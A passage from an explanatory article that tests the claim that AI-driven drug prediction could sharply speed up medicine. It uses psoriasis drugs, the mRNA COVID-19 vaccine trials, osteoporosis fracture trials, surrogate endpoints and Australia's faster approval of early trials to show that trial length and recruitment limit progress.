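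But a trial must also look for side effects, which can take far more patients than showing that a drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people. The drug zasocitinib outperformed another drug, deucravacitinib, by so much that a trial with about 55 patients in each group would usually have detected the difference, yet zasocitinib's maker, Takeda, has Phase III data on nearly 3,000 patients.

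Amodei's main example is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which use molecules that carry instructions for making a protein. He says they were approved in nine months, but US regulators granted only emergency authorisation in December 2020 and did not fully approve the first vaccine until the following August. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of more than 40,000 people, 170 caught the disease, and only eight of them had received the vaccine. An effect that strong was clear early. If the vaccine had done nothing, at least 19 of the first 20 cases would have been among unvaccinated participants in only about one in 50,000 trials.

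The vaccines' speed also had other causes. The virus was spreading so fast that cases built up within months. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another, and volunteers were easy to find. Scientists also knew from related viruses which protein to target, which is consistent with Scannell and Bosley's argument. A cancer drug that worked just as well would have few of these advantages, so nine months is a poor guide to what better drugs alone could achieve.

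Osteoporosis is a harder case for Amodei's argument. The drugs usually work, but Phase III trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are uncommon even in people at high risk and researchers have to wait for enough of them. A trial of a perfect drug would need fewer people, but researchers would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

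Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Teslo blames the cost of the trials, which probably does deter investors. Scannell and Bosley's hypothesis suggests that the good rat model may also be a reason, because it has already led to good drugs and left less for new ones to add. Either way, better predictions don't guarantee a steady supply of new treatments.

Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for diseases where a benefit shows up quickly, such as psoriasis, and weakest for those that develop over years. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait with a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, bone density could stand in for fractures, but getting it recognised for this purpose took 12 years of work. Teslo says the delay came mainly from scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation, not a lack of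 scientific knowledge.

A 2015 study suggests that shorter trials would attract more research. The FDA relies on short-term surrogate endpoints, which allow shorter trials, in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment in research. The two groups also differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap.

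Amodei thinks that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, could reduce the number of rounds of trials needed. Teslo wants early trials to go faster, because researchers learn from them how drugs behave in people. She proposes that the US copy Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a separate review by the national regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast. Data from early trials could help AI systems make better predictions, but a faster start wouldn't shorten the years of follow-up in a fracture trial.
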